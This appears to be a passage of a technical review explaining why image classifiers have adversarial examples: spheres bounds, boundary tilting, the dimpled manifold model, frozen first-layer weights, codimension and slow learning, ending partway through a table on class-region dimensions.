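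Training with noise works less well on photographs. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation up to 0.15. It classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, and they found that such training improved robustness to small perturbations only moderately. The network had overfitted its training images, a problem that training on 66 million curves seems to have prevented on Squiggles.

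### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports a nearly opposite result with an even simpler dataset. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre, usually in 500 dimensions. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one has radius 1.3. The classifier takes a point's coordinates as input and predicts which sphere the point is on. Every point on either sphere is equally likely.

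The attack keeps each point on the manifold by rescaling it to its original distance from the centre after every PGD step. The point stays on the sphere it started on, so its true class can't change.

After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units classified 20 million test points without error. The attack nevertheless found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the outer sphere is 0.3 away, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. In flat slices through random directions, the network's decision boundary was nearly a perfect circle halfway between the spheres. In a slice through two directions that the attack had found, the network misclassified the entire outer circle as part of the inner sphere.

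Gilmer and colleagues proved that something like this must happen to any classifier that makes any appreciable number of mistakes on the spheres. Let E be the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, μ the share of the sphere that E covers, and d(E) the average distance from a random point of the sphere to the nearest point of E. Then, up to a constant factor,

$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

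The proof has three steps.

1. Among all sets that cover a share μ of the sphere, the one farthest from a random point on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. This is a known isoperimetric theorem. Whatever shape the real error set has, its errors are at least as close as those of a cap of the same size.
2. When n is large, any single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers a share μ therefore begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator.
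3. By the same approximation, a typical point is within about 1/√n of the equator. To reach the cap it has to climb roughly the height at which the cap begins.

On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator, far from most of the surface. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% begins at a height of 0.10. Almost all of the surface is near the equator in 500 dimensions, so almost every point is near the cap.

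Making the classifier more accurate increases the average distance to the nearest error very slowly, because Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) barely grows as the error rate μ shrinks. At an error rate of one in ten million, the bound on that distance is 0.23. For the distance to reach 0.3, the width of the gap between the spheres, the error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100 billion. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and five training set sizes, and all the measured distances were close to the bound. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did no better for its error rate than a network with one hidden layer.

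The bound explains why rare errors are close to everything, but it doesn't explain why training leaves any errors at all. The simplest of the three networks squares its hidden units and adds them up. After a rotation of the coordinates, its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1 ,$$

and it separates the two spheres perfectly if and only if every αᵢ is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned such values and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 values were outside the range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (The caption of their histogram gives 394 wrong values and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

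Many of the αᵢ can be wrong with little harm because their errors cancel. Suppose half of the αᵢ are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so that all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length along each group of axes, so its sum is about 0.8, which is below 1. The chance that a random point has enough of its squared length along the first group for the sum to reach 1 is less than one in a trillion. But an attacker can move a point there deliberately. Turning it 15 degrees towards those axes, a distance of 0.26, raises the share of its squared length along them from 50% to 75% and the sum to 1.

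Ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to correct this, because it minimises the average loss. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the network from a perfect solution, the average loss continued to fall, but adversarial examples had reappeared after 1,000 steps.

### Why the two experiments disagree

On the spheres, a network whose error rate is too low to measure still has an on-manifold error near almost every point. On Squiggles, a latent attack finds few errors in a network that misclassifies 1.25% of curves. Kindermans and Staats object that a perturbation of a 500-dimensional point can't be imperceptible, since nobody perceives the points at all. They also point out that the spheres are disconnected, so no path along the manifold leads from one class to the other.

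The second objection matters because every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer one, so the dataset has no hard cases that could excuse an error. An attacker can also move any distance along a sphere without changing the true class, whereas on Squiggles the true class starts to change as the attack grows, which limits how far the attacker can go.

The distances also differ when measured in standard deviations. On the inner sphere, a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the average distance to an error, 0.18, is four standard deviations. Most of the numbers in the Squiggles code have a standard deviation of 1, so the most effective latent attack moved less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The Gaussian version of the isoperimetric theorem would put an error within about 2.2 standard deviations of half the curves. That is about 30 times as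 far as the attack moved, so the two results are compatible.

The spheres refute the off-manifold account as a general law, since a network can have adversarial examples almost everywhere that all lie on the manifold. But the spheres have codimension 1, meaning the only way off them is straight in or straight out, so they can't show what happens when there are thousands of normal directions. Squiggles has that many, as photographs do, and off-manifold errors are far more common there than on-manifold ones.

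### How much of this carries over to photographs

A network for photographs won't have 66 million clean, correctly labelled examples of a surface this simple. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested a case in between. They rendered half a million images of three-dimensional objects, using a few dozen numbers for the camera and the lights to determine each scene. They searched for small changes to the camera that would make a network misclassify the object. For a ResNet-18, they found such a change for 71% of the images it had classified correctly, and the average change was 1.83% of the camera's range. For vision transformers, a newer kind of network, the figure was about 85%. Changes to the lighting worked less often, in 42% of cases for the ResNet-18.

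Each of these images belongs to the distribution that the networks trained on, so on-manifold errors can be common in realistic pictures. However, the ResNet-18 misclassified 25% of ordinary test images, and its errors were scattered across all camera positions. With errors this frequent, no special geometry is needed to explain why one lies close to a given image. These networks are more like the Squiggles network with 33,000 training curves than the one with 66 million.

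Madan and colleagues' experiments on simpler data also suggest that these errors depend on the amount of training. They trained networks to classify random points by which of two cubes they came from. With few training points, a search within the cubes found an error near every test point, even when test accuracy exceeded 99%. With enough training points, the search no longer found errors nearby. But going from 20 to 100 dimensions multiplied the number of points needed by almost 100, and in 500 dimensions ten million were not enough.

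The spheres bound doesn't seem to apply to photographs. It assumes the data is spread evenly in all directions, but images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST by looking for an error set that covers 1% of the digits but is far from the rest. They used the 1% that lie farthest along the direction of greatest variation. The average L2 distance to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for the errors of an ordinary convolutional network, which covered 0.7% of the digits. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows a network to make as many mistakes as this one and still be about five times as robust.

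*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turned this check into a general method, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans refined in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). For CIFAR-10, they looked for a region that contains at least 5% of the images and gains as few others as possible when it expands by 8/255 in L∞ norm. Their best region contained 5.22% of test images before expanding and 6.28% after. A classifier that was wrong in exactly this region would have a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, whereas the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested has 0%. Constructing that classifier requires the true label of every image, and Prescott and colleagues don't claim that a network could learn it. Their search also ignored the labels, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues are essential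 for finding the real limit. Still, the region's existence shows that the geometry of the images doesn't make adversarial examples unavoidable.

Classes of photographs may be compact enough to avoid the problem in principle. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) confines each of two classes to a small part of a sphere in 100 dimensions, and a simple classifier then becomes quite robust. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found that classes of real images occupy a share of pixel space that shrinks at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Bounds like those for the spheres are therefore uninformative for these classes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the spheres mechanism probably doesn't explain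 practical adversarial examples by itself.

Resolution still affects how easily a network is fooled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several sizes and trained separate networks on each. Fooling one network on 90% of vegetable seed images took a tenth of the mean squared change per pixel at 400 by 400 pixels that it took at 64 by 64. The trend was the same between 60 and 120 pixels for squiggles, whose manifold had the same dimension at every size. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

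## Why the decision boundary runs close to the data

In the dimpled-manifold experiments, adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 photographs had an average L2 length of about 0.3, so a typical photograph must lie within about 0.3 of a decision boundary. Manifold-based explanations all start from the fact that training adjusts a classifier until it gives the right answers on images from the data manifold M, but those images contain no information about how the answer should change in directions normal to M. The classifier's behaviour in those directions depends on its random starting weights and on the training method.

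In principle, a classifier's score could behave in almost any way off the data manifold M. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem by Anders and colleagues about smooth surfaces that have at least one normal direction. For any choice of normal vectors along the surface that could be the gradient of a function, there is a function r that is zero on the surface and has those gradients there. Adding r to a classifier's score changes no prediction on M, but it can make the score change arbitrarily fast as one moves off M. *How to track your tangent space* adds that real networks have less freedom because they are limited by their capacity, the optimiser and any regularisation. So there must be a reason why training produces a steep slope in some normal directions when a gentle one would fit the data equally well.

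### Tilting a flat boundary

The boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin proposed is the simplest case. Suppose the training data are two points on a horizontal line, (1, 0) in the positive class and (−1, 0) in the negative class. The line is the data manifold, and the vertical direction is normal to it. A linear classifier with weights (1, k) gives the point (x₁, x₂) the score x₁ + kx₂ and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. The two points score 1 and −1 whatever k is, so the classifier gets both right. But the distance from either point to the boundary is

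$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},$$

which is 1 when k = 0, about 0.10 when k = 10, and 0.01 when k = 100.

At k = 10, the boundary makes an angle of only 5.7 degrees with the line of data. The shortest path from (1, 0) to the boundary goes 0.0099 to the left and 0.099 down, almost perpendicular to the line. An attack that stays on the line still has to move the point a distance of 1.

Tilting also explains why random noise has so little effect. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector typically has 1/55 of its length along any given direction, so noise would need a length of about 5.5 to cover the 0.10 between the point and the boundary.

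Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so Tanay and Griffin also worked out what tilting costs when the variance is small but not zero. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in one direction and v in another. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction, from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂, changes the following share of the predictions:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan\!\big(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta_2\big) - \arctan\!\big(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta_1\big)\Big].$$

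If v is one millionth, tilting the decision boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the predictions but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

### What would make a boundary tilt

A boundary can tilt without losing accuracy, and Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They tested this with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers trained to leave the widest gap between the boundary and the training data. They measured tilt by the deviation angle, the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, its distance from each is proportional to the cosine of this angle.

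Tanay and Griffin's first test used artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images per class ignored the left half, and its boundary didn't tilt. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, about half of which could be classified only by memorising them. An SVM with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, misclassified most of these images, and its deviation angle was about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, and the angle rose to about 87 degrees. The class averages were then only about a twentieth as far from the boundary as they could have been, and the adversarial perturbations looked like faint noise.

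Handwritten digits gave a similar result. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation of an SVM that separates threes from sevens, the deviation angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularisation, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the weights shifted to directions in which the digits barely vary. Fixing the remaining training errors required using small differences between images, which need large weights to change a prediction.

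The SVM never tilted towards directions with no variance, because those directions can't help it fit anything. Tanay and Griffin's evidence therefore applies to directions in which the data vary a little, but not to directions strictly normal to a flat manifold, in which the data don't vary.

They suggest that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same problem. Regularisation may not fix it, since it fails even for linear classifiers if the features have been rescaled. When they rescaled the digits so that every principal component had the same variance, the best regularised SVM misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its prediction. The rescaling had amplified components that contained almost nothing but rounding error, and the penalty treated them like any others. A deep network computes its own features, so a penalty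 on its weights may fail to prevent the boundary from tilting for the same reason.

But overfitting can't be the only cause. The Squiggles network trained on each curve only once, so it had little chance to overfit, yet tiny pixel perturbations still made it misclassify most curves.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would turn the gradient back towards the manifold. Consistent with this, Bordt and colleagues found that a larger part of the gradient was tangent to the manifold after adversarial training. But other accounts of adversarial training predict the same change.

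### The dimpled manifold model

Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed a more detailed account of training in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture the data manifold as a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue clusters of training images arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. The decision boundary of their trained network was almost horizontal and lay very close to the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

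According to the model, training reaches this shape in two phases.

1. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves towards the manifold. If it starts well above the sheet, every training image below it gets the same label, so the images of one class are all wrong. Correcting them pulls the boundary down, while the other class exerts almost no pull because its images are already on the correct side.
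2. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends into shallow dimples that put each cluster on its correct side.

Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin sheet of metal that training hammers into shape. Shallow dimples need less bending than walls, and they are enough to separate the classes if the classifier's score changes steeply in a direction normal to the manifold. That steep slope also puts adversarial examples close to the data. Most normal directions are harmless in this model. The input space has thousands of dimensions and the boundary has only one fewer, so most directions normal to the manifold run along the boundary, and only the direction across it is dangerous.

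According to the model, adversarial perturbations don't resemble the target class because they point away from the manifold, whereas real images of that class lie along it. In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to bend more sharply, which makes training harder and can reduce accuracy on clean images. In a deep dimple, the nearest part of the boundary may be to the side rather than straight off the manifold, which would explain why perturbations for robust networks look more meaningful.

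Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the network's wrong answer, and trained a second network on these images alone. Surprisingly, the second network classified ordinary test images well above chance. On the dimpled account, this happens because the second network learns a boundary in the same place as the first. Suppose the first boundary passes ε below the cats. An attack moves each cat 2ε down, to ε below the boundary, where its new label is "guacamole". The second network has to put these images on the guacamole side, so its boundary passes ε above them, which is again ε below the original cats.

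This argument assumes that the second network's cat side is also on top. If the sides were reversed, the boundary could pass 3ε below the cats and fit the new labels equally well, but the network would classify the real cats as guacamole. That boundary would have to bend more, so the argument depends on the premise that training tends to produce gentle bends.

### How well the experiments support it

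Shamir and colleagues watched both phases directly by training a network with 4,000 hidden units on points along a line in two dimensions and on points in a plane in three dimensions. In both cases, the boundary approached the data within the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then formed dimples. However, both manifolds were flat and had codimension 1.

In a high-dimensional experiment, the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to a ResNet-50's decision boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs of training and then fluctuated without falling further. Clinging predicts this pattern, but the measurement can't establish that the boundary follows the manifold. The boundary could pass close to every test image but lie far from the manifold between them, and the distance would also shrink if the network's output became steeper in every direction. The distance was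 also already small before training. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), a thesis on the model, develops a curvature-related measure of decision boundaries that might make such claims easier to test.

In Shamir and colleagues' experiments, restricting adversarial perturbations to tangent directions made them about four to six times as long, but restricting them to normal directions made them only 3%, 1% and 2% longer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

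The small increase is weaker support than it seems, because removing a few directions from an attack lengthens it only slightly, wherever those directions point. If the score is roughly linear over such short distances, and a share s of an unrestricted perturbation's squared length is tangent, removing the tangent part lengthens the attack by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). The measured angles imply that s is about 7%, 3% and 3% on the three datasets, so the attack should lengthen by about 4%, 2% and 2%. Removing the same number of random directions would have lengthened it by 1% or 2%.

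The pictures are harder to dismiss. Shamir and colleagues split perturbations into parts tangent and normal to the data manifold. When a perturbation made the network classify an 8 as a 2, the tangent part opened the two loops of the 8, while the normal part looked meaningless. When a photograph of a plane was perturbed to be classified as a ship, the tangent part tinted the grass blue. On ImageNet the tangent changes were too small to see clearly.

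Shamir and colleagues leave open why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Both networks' decision boundaries run close to the same manifold, but this doesn't fully explain the transfer, because each network could place the same wrong class in a different direction normal to the manifold.

### Weights that training never changes

The metal-sheet picture is informal, but part of it can be proved. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data that lie exactly on a flat subspace P through the origin. P has D − ℓ dimensions, so its codimension is ℓ. The network has m hidden neurons and computes the score

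$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

where the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each weight vector wᵢ starts as random Gaussian noise with variance 1/D per coordinate, the usual choice. The output weights uᵢ are 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay fixed, so training changes only the wᵢ.

Let L be the loss on a single example, xⱼ the training inputs and yⱼ = ±1 their labels. The gradient of the total loss with respect to one weight vector is

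$$\sum_j L'\big(y_j N(x_j)\big)\; y_j\, u_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x_j > 0]\; x_j .$$

Everything before the final xⱼ is a scalar, so each gradient step adds multiples of training inputs to wᵢ. These inputs all lie in P, so every change to wᵢ does too. The part of wᵢ normal to P therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weights always multiply zero, so they never affect the loss and never change. If an attacker brightens that pixel, those random weights start to affect the score.

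The size of this effect follows from the starting weights. At a point x₀ in P, the normal part of the score's gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons, those whose input wᵢ·x₀ is positive, where ŵᵢ is the frozen part of wᵢ. The ŵᵢ are independent random vectors with squared length about ℓ/D, and each uᵢ² equals 1/m. If a neurons are active, the squared length of the sum is therefore about aℓ/(mD). The theorem guarantees at least half of that:

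$$\big\lVert \text{normal part of } \nabla N(x_0) \big\rVert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2\,m\,D}}$$

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half of the neurons are active and almost all directions are normal, the bound is 0.5. Moving an image a distance of 1 could then change its score by about 0.5, while an image whose pixels have size about 1 has length √D, or 55 for CIFAR-10.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, since the slope might flatten out before the score changes sign. Melamed and colleagues therefore also construct one. For an input with a positive score, they add up the frozen parts of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. Moving in this direction activates the negative neurons more strongly without activating the positive ones more. The direction is the same for every input in the class, and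 a step of length at most

$$8\sqrt{2}\; N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{a'}\sqrt{\frac{D}{\ell}}$$

changes the predicted class, where a′ is the number of active neurons with negative output weights. The opposite direction works for inputs with a negative score.

This second theorem requires a codimension of at least 32(m − 1) log(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden neurons for images the size of CIFAR-10's and about 200 for ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof. The perturbation is small only if the score N(x₀) is small. They argue that training effectively stops once the least certain training points have a score of about log²D, which is far below √D when D is very large. At the size of CIFAR-10, though, log²D is 64 and √D is 55. The theorem describes what happens as dimensions grow and doesn't predict how far away the adversarial examples of an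 actual image network are.

### Shrinking the frozen weights

If frozen starting weights cause the vulnerability, smaller ones should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that the normal gradient shrinks in proportion to the size of the starting weights. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1/(√2 D) instead of the usual 1/√D, which is 78 times smaller for CIFAR-10, the normal gradient is at most 1/√D. An attack in normal directions then has to be about as long as the image to flip the sign of a typical score.

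Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight at each step, has the same effect. After T steps with learning rate η and penalty λ, the frozen parts are multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking them 78-fold takes about 87,000 steps. The MNIST classifier in the dimpled-manifold experiments was trained with much weaker settings for about 12,000 steps, which would have shrunk the frozen parts by only about 1%.

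Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on three-layer networks, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal directions. Scaling down the first layer's initial weights increased the length of both unrestricted attacks and attacks normal to the data subspace, but hardly changed the length of attacks within it. This is better evidence than a measured angle because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect in the predicted directions.

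The projection onto 32 directions matters, however, because it removes all variance in the others. In real photographs, the leftover variation is large compared with adversarial perturbations. Melamed and colleagues find that 216 principal directions capture 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so the remaining 5% amounts to a length of about 3 in a typical image, ten times the length of an adversarial perturbation. Training therefore does change the weights in the remaining directions. Long training with weight decay is also routine for image classifiers, but it doesn't make them robust.

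### Deeper networks and curved manifolds

The freezing argument partly extends to deep networks. In any fully connected network, the gradient for the first layer is again a sum of training inputs multiplied by numbers, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the parts of those weights normal to the data subspace. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately, can change them unless the subspace lines up with the pixel axes. Convolutional layers are different because the same small filter slides over the whole image, so a weight that multiplies a blank corner also multiplies the pen strokes. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) puts an upper limit on how much the output of a ReLU network of any depth can vary in normal directions, using the fact that a ReLU never magnifies a change. An upper limit on the effect of frozen weights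 doesn't prove that a deep network has adversarial examples.

Curvature is a bigger obstacle. The proof needs directions that are orthogonal to every training image, and a curved surface may leave none, even if it has few dimensions. A direction that is normal to the surface at one image can be tangent to it at another, where training does change the weights in that direction. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 almost certainly span all 3,072 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues ask, as an open problem, under what conditions a network trained on a curved manifold has small adversarial perturbations in normal directions.

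If a flat manifold doesn't pass through the origin, training can change the weights in a direction normal to it. In Shamir and colleagues' pictures, the data lie at height 0.5, so the height acts as a constant input and training changes its weights. This may be why the decision boundary stays close to the data in their examples. In a space with thousands of normal directions, an offset like this lets training change the weights in only one of them.

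### Codimension leaves more room for errors

A robust classifier has to be correct throughout the tube of radius ε around M. Adversarial training tries to achieve this by making the classifier correct in a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the share of the tube that these balls fill shrinks to zero as the codimension grows, if the number of training images stays the same. If the manifold is flat and two-dimensional, and the training points form a regular grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the manifold, their bound on the share simplifies to π/D, which is 0.6% in 500 dimensions.

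Their experiments show the same trend. They trained networks to separate two circles with radii 1 and 3, using 1,000 points on each, and then added dimensions in which the data were constant. The more dimensions they added, the easier the networks were to fool. They also used adversarial training with ε = 1 on 450 points from two parallel squares a distance of 2 apart. They still found adversarial examples at distances below 1, and these distances shrank as the codimension rose.

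Volume gives a somewhat misleading picture of this failure. In high dimensions, almost all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, which an attack limited to a fraction of ε cannot reach. With 450 training points, each test point was exactly 1 away from the nearest training points, so any step off the square left the radius-1 balls around them. But Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also used 1,682 and 6,498 points, which reduced the distance to 0.5 and 0.25. By Pythagoras, steps of up to 0.87 and 0.97 off the square then stay inside a ball, whatever the codimension. The extra points helped mainly when the codimension was low, so at high codimension the network must have failed to learn the correct labels even inside the balls.

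A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, resisted every attack on the squares when trained on only 450 points. Stepping straight off a square moves a point away from all the training points on that square by similar amounts, so the nearest one stays the nearest until the step is about halfway to the other square. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that this classifier can need exponentially fewer training points than one that is only guaranteed to be correct in balls around its training points. So high codimension lets the boundary run close to the data in more directions, as happens in neural networks, but doesn't force it to.

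The nearest-neighbour classifier's results on MNIST were less impressive. With L∞ perturbations of up to 0.5, it classified 78% of digits correctly, while the robust network of Mądry and colleagues scored 0%. However, that attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it too, although many of the altered digits had begun to look like the target class.

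Salvatore and colleagues point out that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, so codimension can't be the full explanation. It could still explain why off-manifold examples are so much closer and easier to find.

### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) point out another weakness in the theorem about frozen weights. If training continues forever, the trained parts of the weights grow without limit while the frozen parts stay the same size. The frozen parts become negligible by comparison, and the vulnerability they cause disappears.

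Haldar and colleagues prove a different theorem that holds in this limit. Their data form K clusters, each with d dimensions, in a space of D dimensions, and g = D − d is the dimension gap. Each cluster also has its own small random offset, with variance τ² in every coordinate. The offsets point partly in directions that the rest of the signal doesn't use. A two-layer ReLU network classifies new points from these clusters correctly with high probability, but it also learns to rely on the offsets, and an attacker can imitate them. The theorem guarantees a successful off-manifold perturbation whose lengths are at most of order

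$$L_2:\ \frac{d}{c\sqrt{K g \tau^2}}, \qquad L_\infty:\ \frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau},$$

where c is the share of clusters that belong to the smaller class.

If the offsets keep the same total length as dimensions are added, gτ² levels off and so does the L2 bound. Only the L∞ bound falls to zero. Much of the dimension gap's effect therefore comes from spreading a perturbation of the same length over more pixels, which changes each one less. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that in L2 norm their bound for on-manifold attacks is comparable to or slightly smaller than the off-manifold bound.

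The offsets also change the situation the theorem describes, because the data then contain information about the class in these directions, and the network learns it. This is closer to Tanay and Griffin's low-variance directions than to the frozen weights of Melamed and colleagues, which reflect no information.

The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. The cluster centres must be nearly perpendicular to each other. With two clusters, gτ² must exceed about 2,900, while another condition keeps Dτ² below the order of d, so the intrinsic dimension would have to be in the thousands. Haldar and colleagues' estimates for CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 32. However, their simulations still found the predicted trends with d = 100, which is outside the proven range. With D fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as d increased. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly, as one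 would expect if networks learn the offsets.

Haldar and colleagues experimented on real images by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases D without changing the distance between any two images. The L2 perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network shrank as the border grew, then levelled off. However, the border is identical in both classes and contains no offset to learn, so the experiment is closer to the frozen-weight setting than to the setting of their theorem.

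They also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The number of pixel values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained on larger pictures were easier to fool at the same L∞ budget, which matches the trend Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found. Enlarging the digits did not make Tanay and Griffin's linear SVMs easier to fool. A regularised SVM puts no weight on the directions that enlargement leaves empty, so extra dimensions alone don't make a classifier vulnerable.

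### Slow learning in directions of low variance

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which reducing images to their principal components did not improve robustness. This suggests that the dimension gap is not the whole problem, since removing the surplus dimensions would then have solved it. The paper attributes the vulnerability to slow training.

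Their example is a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To classify these correctly, the classifier needs a second feature that varies little, the presence of a beak. Gradient descent learns this feature much more slowly. The loss curves most sharply in the high-variance direction, and the step size has to be small enough for that direction. Progress per step in the low-variance direction is then smaller by roughly the ratio of the variances. If the beak feature has a hundredth of the standard deviation of wing length, it takes around 10,000 times as many steps to learn.

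Haldar and colleagues prove versions of this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In their neural network example, training and test accuracy reached 100% by epoch 100, but the boundary was still close to the data and kept moving away long afterwards. When the high-variance features were enough to separate the classes, the boundary settled quickly. They report large gains in robustness from very long training and from second-order optimisers, which correct for differences in curvature. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals, reduced the gains.

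This account explains how a boundary can stay close to the data without overfitting, as it does on Squiggles. It also weakens the objection that frozen weights disappear in the limit, since training never reaches that limit.

This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin's finding that boundaries moved closer to typical images as the classifiers fitted the training data more fully. The difference probably depends on how wide a gap the low-variance features leave between the classes. A beak separates birds from insects cleanly, so a classifier that learns it fully can place the boundary far from both. In Tanay and Griffin's noisy images, only tiny accidental differences separated the classes, so even the boundary with the widest possible gap was close to all the images. Bordt and colleagues' measurements on real image networks look more like the noisy-image case, because the tangent part of the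 gradient fell as the networks fitted the labels more closely.

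## How much of input space each class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues measured how far an arbitrary image is from the region of input space that a network assigns to a given class. The distances discussed so far were from an attacked image to the data manifold, or from a photograph to the nearest decision boundary. They argue that class regions have so many dimensions, and fill so much of the space, that any photograph of a dog lies very close to the regions for "cat", "truck" and "frog", so an attack only ever needs a small change. Their account uses the data manifold only as a standard for how small a class's region ought to be.

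### Sampling a class region

The region for class c is the set of all images that the network assigns to c with a probability above 0.9:

$$S_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Salvatore and colleagues call this set a perceptual manifold. The region for "cat" contains photographs of cats, but also any pattern of noise that the network classifies as a cat with at least 90% probability. They sampled it by gradient ascent, which works like PGD but starts from a noise image whose pixel values are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each step raises the probability of c, and the ascent stops once that probability passes 0.9. The image may move any distance as long as its pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

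### Two estimates of dimension

The first estimate is the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction, then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If one direction has variance 1 and 99 others each have variance 0.01, the ratio is about 3.9, because each low-variance direction adds little.

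The second estimate, called two nearest neighbours, is local. For each sample, let μ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of samples within a radius r grows like rᵈ, so the share of samples whose ratio exceeds μ is

$$P(\text{ratio} > \mu) = \mu^{-d}.$$

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is at least 10% farther away than the first for 83% of samples. In 100 dimensions, this is true of fewer than one sample in 10,000. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope −d, which Salvatore and colleagues fitted to the measured ratios. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with d. Even with a million samples per class, their estimates of d for class regions were still rising, so Salvatore and colleagues treat these estimates as lower bounds.

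### Fragile and robust networks

The table gives typical values for one class. CLIP is a model that matches images with text.

| Network | D | Participation ratio, class region | Participation ratio, photographs | Two nearest neighbours, class region | Two nearest neighbours, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
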